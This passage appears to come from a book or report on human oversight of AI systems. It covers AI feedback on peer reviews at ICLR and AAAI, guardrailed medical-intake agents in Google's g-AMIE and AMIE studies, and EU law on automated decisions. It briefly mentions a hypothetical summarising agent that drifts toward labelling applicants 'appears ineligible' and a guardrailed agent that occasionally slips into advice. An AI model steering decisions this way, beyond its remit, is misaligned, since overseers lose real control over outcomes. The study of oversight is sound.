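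The study counts both revisions as feedback that a reviewer took up. By its count, reviewers took up 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions. A language model did the counting, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set of 222 items, so the total is probably about right. However, the total does not distinguish reviewers who reconsidered their reviews from those who just copied the feedback.

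### The randomised trial

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second, and all in the third. That came to 22,467 reviews, with 22,364 left as controls. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews, and reviewers changed 5,031 of those by more than a few characters.

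| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that changed | 9.4% | 26.6% | Control reviews; reviews that received feedback |
| Average growth of a review | 7 words | 21 words | Control reviews; all reviews in line for feedback |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words | Control reviews; all reviews in line for feedback |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words | Control reviews; all reviews in line for feedback |
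| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% | Papers with no review in line for feedback; papers with at least one |

Most of these are *intention-to-treat* comparisons, which compare everyone randomly selected for feedback with everyone not selected, whether or not the feedback arrived. Of the selected reviews, 3,521 (15.7%) received no feedback, because the pipeline failed its tests twice on 829 and found nothing to improve in the other 2,692.

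Those 2,692 were presumably among the better reviews. The control group contains equally good ones, but nobody knows which they are, because the pipeline never ran on control reviews. If the researchers had dropped the good reviews from the feedback group alone, they would have compared a weaker set of reviews with the full control group. Keeping them in makes the comparison fair, but understates the effect on reviewers who got feedback.

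The 26.6% figure leaves these reviews out, but a cautious calculation gives a similar result. If none of the 3,521 reviewers without feedback had changed anything, 5,031 of 22,467 reviews (22.4%) would have changed, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. So the feedback led many reviewers to revise.

It is harder to say whether the revisions were improvements. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average, but reviewers chose whether to revise, and those who submitted early were more likely to. The increase may therefore partly reflect more diligent reviewers. The intention-to-treat estimate, which avoids this problem, is 14 extra words per review.

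Two AI researchers also compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews that incorporated more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result is weak evidence about the typical recipient, who changed nothing. Zou and Thakkar omit this restriction in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* when they write that feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases. Length may also have favored the revised versions, as Thakkar and colleagues themselves cite research showing that length strongly biases people who judge reviews.

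Longer rebuttals are similarly ambiguous. The researchers interpreted the extra 48 words as a sign of engagement, perhaps because clearer reviews gave authors more to respond to. But longer rebuttals also take authors more work, and the trial did not measure whether the papers improved.

The acceptance rate was 1.5 percentage points higher among papers with at least one review selected to receive feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. As Zou and Thakkar note, this is consistent with the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion without arguing for or against a paper, but the trial does not rule out an effect on acceptance. If the three groups were equal in size and papers can be treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. An effect of 3 points across all 11,553 papers in the trial would change the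 outcome for about 350 of them.

Equal acceptance rates could also hide changes in which papers got in. Suppose more specific criticism led reviewers to reject 100 weak papers, and more specific questions helped researchers successfully defend 100 strong ones. The rate would stay the same, but the conference would have a better programme. The rate would also stay the same if weak papers displaced strong ones. Telling these cases apart would require an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

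Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of controls. Average scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The agent had no access to the scores, but its feedback may have prompted a few reviewers to reconsider theirs, with no clear tendency to raise or lower them.

### A complete AI review at AAAI-26

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in under 24 hours for less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

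The system first converts each paper into structured text, because the model had misread equations and tables when it worked from the PDF alone. Five stages then examine the paper in turn:

1. The *story* stage looks at the problem, the gap the authors say they fill, and whether the evidence supports their main claim.
2. The *presentation* stage looks at clarity and organisation.
3. The *evaluations* stage looks at datasets, comparisons with other methods and statistics. It can run code.
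4. The *correctness* stage checks equations, proofs and algorithms, and it can run code too.
5. The *significance* stage searches the web for related work. Its instructions restrict it to published papers, which keeps out unvetted claims but also the most recent competitors.

Each stage receives the paper and the prompts and results of all earlier stages. The model then drafts a review, checks it for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revises it.

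Passing everything forward helps to prevent mistakes like the grant office's letter to the widow, which came from missing context, but it also carries any misreading in the story stage into the four later stages and the draft. The self-critique rereads the paper and may catch the error, but it runs on the same model as the other stages, OpenAI's GPT-5, so it may make the same mistake. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) had described different models at each stage, but Biswas and colleagues report that GPT-5 handled them all.

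A smaller OpenAI model then checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed an author's identity. The team read every review the model flagged. The model did not have the papers, so it could not have caught false technical criticisms. The team had also run the first 30% of papers through the five stages and inspected the output by hand before running the rest.

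Invented references, a well-known weakness of language models, were rare. The team checked 1,356 citations from 100 randomly chosen reviews, and all were correct except one, which named the wrong venue for a real paper.

### Reviews without scores

The AI reviews contained no scores, ratings or recommendations. AAAI's FAQ states that subjective judgements remain with the human reviewers and that people make all the decisions.

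Leaving out the score removes one easy way for a model to influence the outcome. Suppose two human reviewers give a paper 6 and 4 out of 10, for an average of 5. An AI score of 3 would lower the average to 4.3, and a senior committee member sorting a long list by average score might never look at the paper again. Without a score, the AI review can influence only people who read it, and they can check its reasons against the paper.

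However, a review without a score can still lean towards rejection. AAAI's format required detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a long list of weaknesses makes a paper look bad even if most of them are trivial. A score would have shown how much weight the system gave them. Without one, the reader had to work out which weaknesses mattered. AAAI wanted people to keep that judgement, but it takes time. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, senior committee members had five days between the deadline for the first reviews and their own recommendations.

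Those first recommendations decided whether a paper went on to a second phase with more human reviews. Authors could respond to the AI review only if their paper reached that phase. Otherwise, they first saw the AI review when they learned of the rejection, so a false criticism could have contributed to the rejection before they had a chance to correct it. False criticisms in human reviews can do the same, but a senior colleague can ask a human reviewer what she meant. That wasn't possible with the AI review, and AAAI did not update it after the authors responded.

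At ICLR, every sentence that reached authors was in a review submitted by a particular person, so a reviewer who pasted in a bad suggestion was responsible for it. In its FAQ, AAAI addresses who is responsible for a wrong AI review by stating that humans make all decisions and that senior committee members must remove harmful content. This makes people responsible for what they do with the review, but no one in particular for its accuracy.

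AAAI also used AI even closer to the decision. After reviewers discussed a paper in the second phase, a senior committee member received an AI summary of the reviews and discussion. Its framing could affect the decision, as in the grant office. If three reviewers dropped an objection after the authors replied and one kept it, the summary could accurately describe the objection as either "disputed" or "largely resolved". Biswas and colleagues evaluate the AI reviews but not these summaries.

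### Planted errors

To measure how well the system finds mistakes, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the initials of the five stages. They had a language model insert errors into 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time, producing 783 altered papers. The full system and the same model with a single prompt each reviewed every altered paper. Another model judged whether each review had found the planted error.

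| Type of error | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found substantially more errors than the single prompt in every category. Each stage was better than the others at finding its own kind of error, which suggests that dividing the criteria helped. But the full system also used several times as many model calls and revised its own draft, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from dividing the criteria.

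The significance row shows that findings were lost at a handoff. The significance stage identified 82 of the 154 errors, but only 69 appeared in the final review, even though the model had the stage's findings when it wrote the review. The grant office's summary left out the violent partner in much the same way. AAAI kept the output of every stage, so someone investigating a particular paper could trace what was left out, but a senior committee member who saw only the final review could not.

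Some of the planted errors were poor tests. Two people independently examined 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should point out. They agreed that nine were too minor and disagreed about the other four. Presentation and significance errors had the lowest acceptance rates, with both people accepting only three of the seven in each category. A system could therefore miss many planted errors in these categories without being a bad reviewer.

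The benchmark also measures only how many planted errors a review finds, not how many of its other criticisms are wrong. A review that lists forty weaknesses is more likely to include the planted one than a review that lists five, and the extra thirty-five do not lower its score. Human reviewers did not take the test, so the results do not show whether the system finds more errors than they do.

### What readers reported

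The survey of authors and committee members gives some idea of what the benchmark leaves out. It drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). The AI reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%.

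Respondents rated AI reviews worse on the remaining three criteria. They thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and made more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In the written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Many also found the reviews too long.

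Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. This supports AAAI's decision to add the AI review without removing a human one.

The ratings warrant caution. People chose whether to respond, and the responses about AI reviews cover fewer than 9% of the papers, even if each concerned a different paper. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because human reviews came with scores that could lead to rejection and AI reviews had no scores. Some of the human reviews may also have been written with AI, since Biswas and colleagues note that reviewers had begun to use it against explicit guidance.

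Among committee respondents, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. The 13.8% is the most relevant figure for the division of work. Influence of this size is not a sign of failure, because an AI review that finds a real gap in a proof should change the reader's mind. However, the survey does not show how often the change was for the better.

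It also depends on people noticing and reporting their own reasons, and they may rely on a machine's output without being aware of it. Area chairs, the people nearest the decision, gave only 12 of the responses about AI reviews, compared with 1,305 from ordinary reviewers.

AAAI gave every paper under full review an AI review. This was fairer to authors in one sense, but it left no control group, so nobody knows how many decisions the AI reviews changed. Comparing acceptance rates with the previous year would not help much, because submissions had doubled and the committee had nearly tripled. A trial like ICLR's could have measured the effect. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random third of papers, it could have compared scores, disagreements and acceptance between the groups. It might also have learned whether the AI reviews had more influence on papers that human reviewers disagreed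 about.

### Rules and experiments since

Limits on a conference's own AI system don't apply to a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot, which will supply both a review and a score if asked. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported an estimate by Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, that models had fully written 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. The true share may be lower, since detectors can mistake reviews written by a person and a model together for fully AI-written ones.

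ICLR responded by reminding reviewers that they had to disclose their use of language models and were responsible for the output. It also ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, according to ICLR (2026). The area chairs considered the flag when they assessed a review's quality, much as they would consider suspicious brevity. They still made the decision, but they could not easily check the detectors' results, because the text of a review does not prove who wrote it.

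*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One banned the use of language models in reviewing, while the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers had broken rules they had explicitly accepted. These reviewers had to review in return for submitting, and the rejected papers were their own.

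For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a language model to write or edit part of a review to show evidence of their own thinking. They must also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and programme chairs may compare the two versions, and a substantial mismatch counts as misrepresentation. The 2025 feedback agent enforced a similar order, because reviewers had to submit a review before seeing any feedback. The new rule depends more on honesty, because a reviewer could have a model write the "original" too. The policy forbids this, but it may be difficult to prove.

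The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, likewise allows AI assistance if reviewers disclose it, read and assess the paper themselves, and verify any AI analysis they rely on. Neither policy makes it easier for reviewers to find time for this work, and many turned to AI because they lacked time.

Some conferences have moved AI further from the decision by offering it to authors before they submit. In September 2026, ICLR gave authors access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which comments on a draft. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues explain in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers and chairs cannot see the comments. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that ICML had kept the tool's feedback separate from reviewing in the same way.

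This arrangement has a practical advantage over the earlier two because authors know their papers better than any reviewer, have a strong interest in finding real mistakes, and can easily ignore false alarms. Among ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% of those with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments. These figures are self-reported, and authors who found the tool useless may have been less inclined to answer. The tool also doesn't help overworked reviewers, except perhaps by improving the papers they receive.

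In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI, to use a language model freely, or to use one with structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method was used, and the organisers record every exchange with the model. The principal investigator is Joydeep Biswas, who led the report on the AAAI pilot. Reviewers and authors must both consent, so participants may be more open to AI than the average researcher. The experiment should show how reviewers use AI help and whether it changes the quality of their reviews. The announced analysis does not cover whether AI help changes which papers the conference accepts.

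## Medical intake by three agents under a doctor's authority

AAAI kept scores out of its AI reviews so that people would have to reach the verdict themselves. Google has tested a medical system in which agents go much further, interviewing the patient, working out a likely diagnosis and writing a treatment plan. A doctor then decides whether to share the diagnosis and plan with the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls the system g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's chatbot for medical conversations.

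The guardrail bans *individualised medical advice* during the interview. This covers any diagnosis, or any recommendation of tests, drugs, referrals or lifestyle changes, that is tailored to the patient. Many countries reserve such advice for licensed professionals.

Google separated the interview from the advice so that a doctor can review the case later. If a doctor had to supervise the conversation live, patients would have to wait until one was free. At the telehealth company Alan, which uses live supervision, a general practitioner must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

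### Interviewing, screening and writing the note

All three of g-AMIE's agents run on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text in three phases. In the first, it takes a general history, updating a summary before each reply, until it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses (a *differential diagnosis*) or reaches a limit on turns. In the second phase, it also updates the list at every turn and asks questions that help distinguish between the candidates. In the last phase, it summarises what it has learned, asks the patient for corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

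The list shapes the questions, though the patient doesn't hear about it during the interview. A reporter made a similar point in Fast Company's *Google is doubling down on generative AI healthcare*, about an earlier plan to try AMIE in a real clinic. Greg Corrado of Google Research had described asking questions without giving advice as a safe place to start, but the reporter objected that some diagnostic framework must guide the choice of questions. If the agent settles too early on acid reflux, it may ask little about the heart, and the doctor will find few answers about it in the transcript.

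The dialogue agent's instructions forbid advice, but Vedadi and colleagues considered this insufficient because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. A guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and revises any that contains advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn, since more would keep the patient waiting. A builder who sets such a limit also needs a safe reply to send if the last attempt fails.

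To test the screening, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations according to whether they contained advice. The students agreed on 80% of the turns. The team based its answer key on the two students who agreed most often, and Gemini matched the key 96% of the time. That figure may overstate Gemini's accuracy, because the team had tuned the prompt on the same conversations. Even at 96%, if errors are independent, a conversation with 13 replies would have about a 41% chance of containing at least one misjudged reply. Some of these errors would be false alarms, which would only lead to a needless revision.

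After the interview, the third agent writes a *SOAP note*, a standard medical record with four sections. The subjective section covers what the patient reports, and the objective section covers measurements and test results. The assessment gives the likely diagnoses, and the plan lists the next steps. The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, then writes the other two from those sections and the transcript. It then drafts a message explaining the diagnosis and plan to the patient.

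The agent rereads the transcript at each step, which gives it a chance to recover from an earlier omission, but it does not always do so. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical symptom of an inflamed gallbladder, and so considered that diagnosis less likely.

The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*. She can edit the note and the message before she either sends the message or, if the case needs more information, asks for a follow-up consultation.

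The doctor therefore reviews a judgement the system has already made. The assessment ranks the possible diagnoses and gives reasons for each, and the message is ready to send. The guardrail controls what the patient hears during the interview but doesn't limit how much of the decision the system prepares.

### The case of Amy Zhang

One case in Google's trial shows how the parts work together. Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old played by an actor, has a burning pain in her stomach after meals. She has vomited twice, has lost two or three kilos and takes ibuprofen for headaches. The answer key gives a stomach or duodenal ulcer as the probable diagnosis.

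The dialogue agent asks the patient about her meals, medicines and family, but not about what the vomit looked like. She mentions that it seemed to contain coffee grounds only when the agent summarises the conversation and asks what it has missed. This can be a sign of internal bleeding and is probably the most urgent fact in the case, so the closing phase was useful.

The agent replies that this "can be a sign of something significant", which comes close to interpreting her symptoms. When she asks whether it could be cancer, the agent declines to discuss specific possibilities and tells her she will get instructions by e-mail after a doctor reviews her case.

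Telling her when to go to hospital would count as individualised advice, which is banned, so she has to wait for that warning until a doctor reads the case. Some of the overseeing doctors later asked for more ways to act from the cockpit, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance. These would help only once a doctor had opened the file.

The draft listed an ulcer as the most likely diagnosis and stomach cancer as a less likely one. It recommended an urgent camera examination of the stomach, an acid-reducing drug and a referral to a specialist. The overseeing doctor added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood, and sent the message.

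That was a useful addition, but the message advised her to avoid spicy food and alcohol without mentioning ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and was missing from the agent's closing summary. In the same scenario, a human clinician's plan included avoiding this type of painkiller. The overseeing doctor could have found the ibuprofen in the transcript.

### The simulated trial

Medical schools often examine students with actors who play patients. Vedadi and colleagues adapted this format to text chat and wrote 60 scenarios. Actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group had 20 primary care doctors, recruited for having no more than five years' experience. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but in many places work with some supervision from a doctor.

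The human clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without being told whether a person or an AI had done the interview. They were instructed to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another group of doctors rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Junior doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
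|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The abstention figures depend on what each rater counted as advice, since only one person judged each interview. Raters found that g-AMIE definitely gave advice in none of its interviews, junior doctors in 15% of theirs, and the other clinicians in 5%. One borderline case was g-AMIE's suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed record of her blood pressure. A junior doctor broke the rule more clearly when he told a patient that he would order blood tests.

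Doctors are used to giving advice when they see fit, and medical schools often teach them to connect their questions to a diagnosis. None of the clinicians had trained for this arrangement or for text consultations. The trial therefore shows that a language model can follow an unfamiliar restriction better than untrained junior doctors. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

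The accuracy figures call for caution too, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, also compared the diagnoses with the answer key. This could have favoured g-AMIE, although the human raters also preferred its diagnoses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Google did not compare review time with the length of an ordinary appointment, in which the doctor can talk to and examine the patient instead of typing. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. In interviews, overseeing doctors described the editing as mentally demanding.

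Doctors rarely stopped g-AMIE's cases, accepting 93.3% of them, but that rate is weak evidence of how well they reviewed the cases. The independent raters considered the overseeing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3%, they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was not enough information to send one.

### When review makes the diagnosis worse

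Across all three groups, the overseeing doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections, most often the plan. Yet in 93.3% of the g-AMIE scenarios, their edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. (The acceptance rate is also 93.3%, by coincidence.)

That means that of the 60 diagnoses, 13 got worse, four got better and 43 stayed at the same level. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the edits did harm and no evidence that they helped. The same doctors improved the diagnosis in 20% of the junior doctors' cases and 16.7% of the other clinicians' cases.

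A simple calculation shows how the same reviewers could help one group and harm another. Suppose a draft is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong drafts and spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *sa*.

A reviewer who corrects 30% of wrong drafts and makes 10% of right ones wrong would raise the accuracy of the junior doctors' drafts by almost nine percentage points if 53.3% of them were right. She would lower the accuracy of g-AMIE's drafts by almost three points if 81.7% of them were right, because she would have fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to make wrong.

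As the drafts improve, review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. When 81.7% of drafts are right, the reviewer must correct wrong ones at about 4.5 times the rate at which she spoils right ones to keep accuracy from falling. When 95% are right, the ratio rises to 19. Vedadi and colleagues suggest a related statistical explanation, *regression towards the mean*, which is the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

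The reviewers may also have had aims the ratings didn't measure. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's notes, for instance by removing the reasons for each possible diagnosis. Others adapted the text for billing or for colleagues who might treat the patient later. A rater comparing the note with an answer key could mark these changes down. A rating of the diagnosis also doesn't measure the value of the hospital warning in Amy Zhang's message. Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing doctors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. These corrections could matter a great deal to a patient even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

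Edits to the treatment plans tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its recommendations for follow-up better. This suggests a clinic might ask the doctor to focus on particular parts of the note, though it would need to test this with its own doctors.

The doctors also had no special training in this kind of review, and they could not examine the patient or ask her a question before deciding. They had to judge the draft using only the conversation it was based on. A doctor who could phone Amy Zhang might have learned that her vomiting had returned, which was not in the conversation.

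It is unclear how much the draft influenced the doctors' thinking. The 43 unchanged ratings could reflect agreement after careful thought, automation bias, or edits that didn't change the diagnosis. Google could test this by asking some doctors for a diagnosis based only on the transcript, before they see g-AMIE's. If their answers differed substantially from those of doctors who saw the draft first, the draft would be influencing a judgement that was supposed to be the doctors' own.

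### A Boston clinic changes the order

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. A preprint appeared in March 2026, and The Lancet has since published the study, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

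One hundred patients with an urgent but non-emergency complaint completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history, as in the earlier trial, but then presented possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their doctor. If a patient asked, it also suggested next steps the doctor might consider.

| | g-AMIE trial | Boston clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors in 60 scenarios | 100 real patients |
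| Model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What the AI could tell the patient | No diagnosis or advice | Possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps |
| Human check on what the patient heard | A doctor approved the message first | A doctor watched live and could stop the chat |
| Who made the final diagnosis | A doctor reviewing the AI's draft | A doctor who saw the patient |
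| The AI's full treatment plan | The reviewing doctor saw and edited it | Only the researchers saw it |

Patients read the possible diagnoses before any doctor had approved them, so they didn't have the protection of an approval point. A supervising doctor watched every chat through a video call with screen sharing and could interrupt if he saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop. He also spoke to the patient afterwards to correct mistakes. This works better for false statements than for frightening ones, because the patient may already have been distressed by reading them.

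The treating doctor, however, had more room for judgement than the reviewers in the g-AMIE trial. She was never the same person as the supervisor. She received the transcript, a summary and the list of possible diagnoses, but no draft plan to approve. She could also consult the patient's medical records, ask further questions and, at in-person visits, examine the patient, so her diagnosis could rest on evidence that AMIE did not have.

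The clinic's handoff was less complete when a resident saw the patient. Residents are doctors still in training, and a senior doctor must oversee their final plan, but only the resident received the transcript. The senior doctor could therefore approve a plan influenced by AMIE's list without having seen the list.

### Safety and usefulness in the clinic

The supervisors did not have to stop any of the chats, but they still had some work to do. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases in which a supervisor spoke up: one checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. For the published version, TechTarget reports one invented statement and five cases in which clinicians clarified something.

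Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 stops a year at a clinic with 10,000 such chats. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone whom staff had judged to need emergency care. None of the participants had to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send a patient there when necessary.

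AMIE's list contained the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases with a completed appointment, ranking it among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. The researchers took the eventual diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor. Accuracy remained high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, so this influence is unlikely to explain the whole result.

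Doctors who did not know the source of each diagnosis and plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the treating doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The treating doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Those doctors had the patient's records and often AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The result supports leaving the plan to the doctor, but it doesn't show how AMIE would perform with the same information.

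The treating doctors returned surveys for 60 appointments, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. Of the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. These are the opinions of the doctors who responded, and they don't show that the changes benefited patients. But 25 of 44 (57%) is a large share for a tool that only prepares the appointment. The comparable figure for AAAI's AI reviews was 13.8%.

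Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one doctor considered the preparation somewhat harmful, fearing that the mention of lymphoma, a cancer, had made the patient anxious. A medically reasonable list can still upset a patient who reads it days before she can discuss it. Under g-AMIE's rules, a doctor could have removed the word from the message or asked for a follow-up consultation instead, but patients who want to prepare for their appointment would then not have seen any of the possibilities in advance.

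In interviews, the treating doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had collected, and that patients arrived better prepared. The supervisors also thought AMIE could save time, but warned that clinicians might rely too heavily on it or fix on its first suggestion. The study could not show that doctors saved time overall, because another doctor had to monitor every chat continuously.

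Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but was not associated with the accuracy of its diagnoses. A clinic that reduced supervision by having doctors review only the cases in which AMIE's confidence was low would therefore miss many of the mistakes it made with high confidence. It would do better to select cases by the severity of the symptoms, or to add a random sample.

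Halfway through the study, after 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. The team expected little loss of quality, but the headline results combine both models, which makes them harder to apply. A clinic that changed models in routine use would need to test the new model and record which version each patient used.

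Google has since tested the AI co-clinician, a system that works with live audio and video. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, one agent, the Talker, speaks with the patient while another, the Planner, checks that the conversation stays within safe clinical limits. g-AMIE's dialogue and guardrail agents divide the work in a similar way. In a randomised study of 120 simulated visits, with doctors playing the patients, experienced doctors still outperformed the system, particularly at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations.

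None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to care with or without the AI, so it is still unknown whether either way of dividing the work leads to better treatment or fewer missed emergencies. A randomized trial could also compare doctors who approve a finished draft with doctors who first record their own diagnosis.

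## European law: when a supporting tool counts as making the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics behaved. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased as incorrect. The agency told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

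In her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. The court read this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

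The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself a decision, even though it was a bank that refused the loan. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and all sides accepted that the calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

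The Court was worried that dividing the work between two companies would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's work would be mere preparation and would fall outside Article 22. OQ could not then have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the finding about how banks behaved. It might therefore not cover a lender that often approved people with poor scores. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner nonetheless drew a wider lesson on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions.

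Suppose the British grant office were instead in an EU country. Its summarising agent has gradually started ending pages with "appears ineligible", and the official refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who get that line. This looks a lot like SCHUFA, except that the council both runs the agents and employs the official, so it holds all the information an applicant might ask for. That weakens the Court's argument about the gap, but the line affects the applicant just as much as a poor credit score would.

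### A later ruling and an unfinished amendment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

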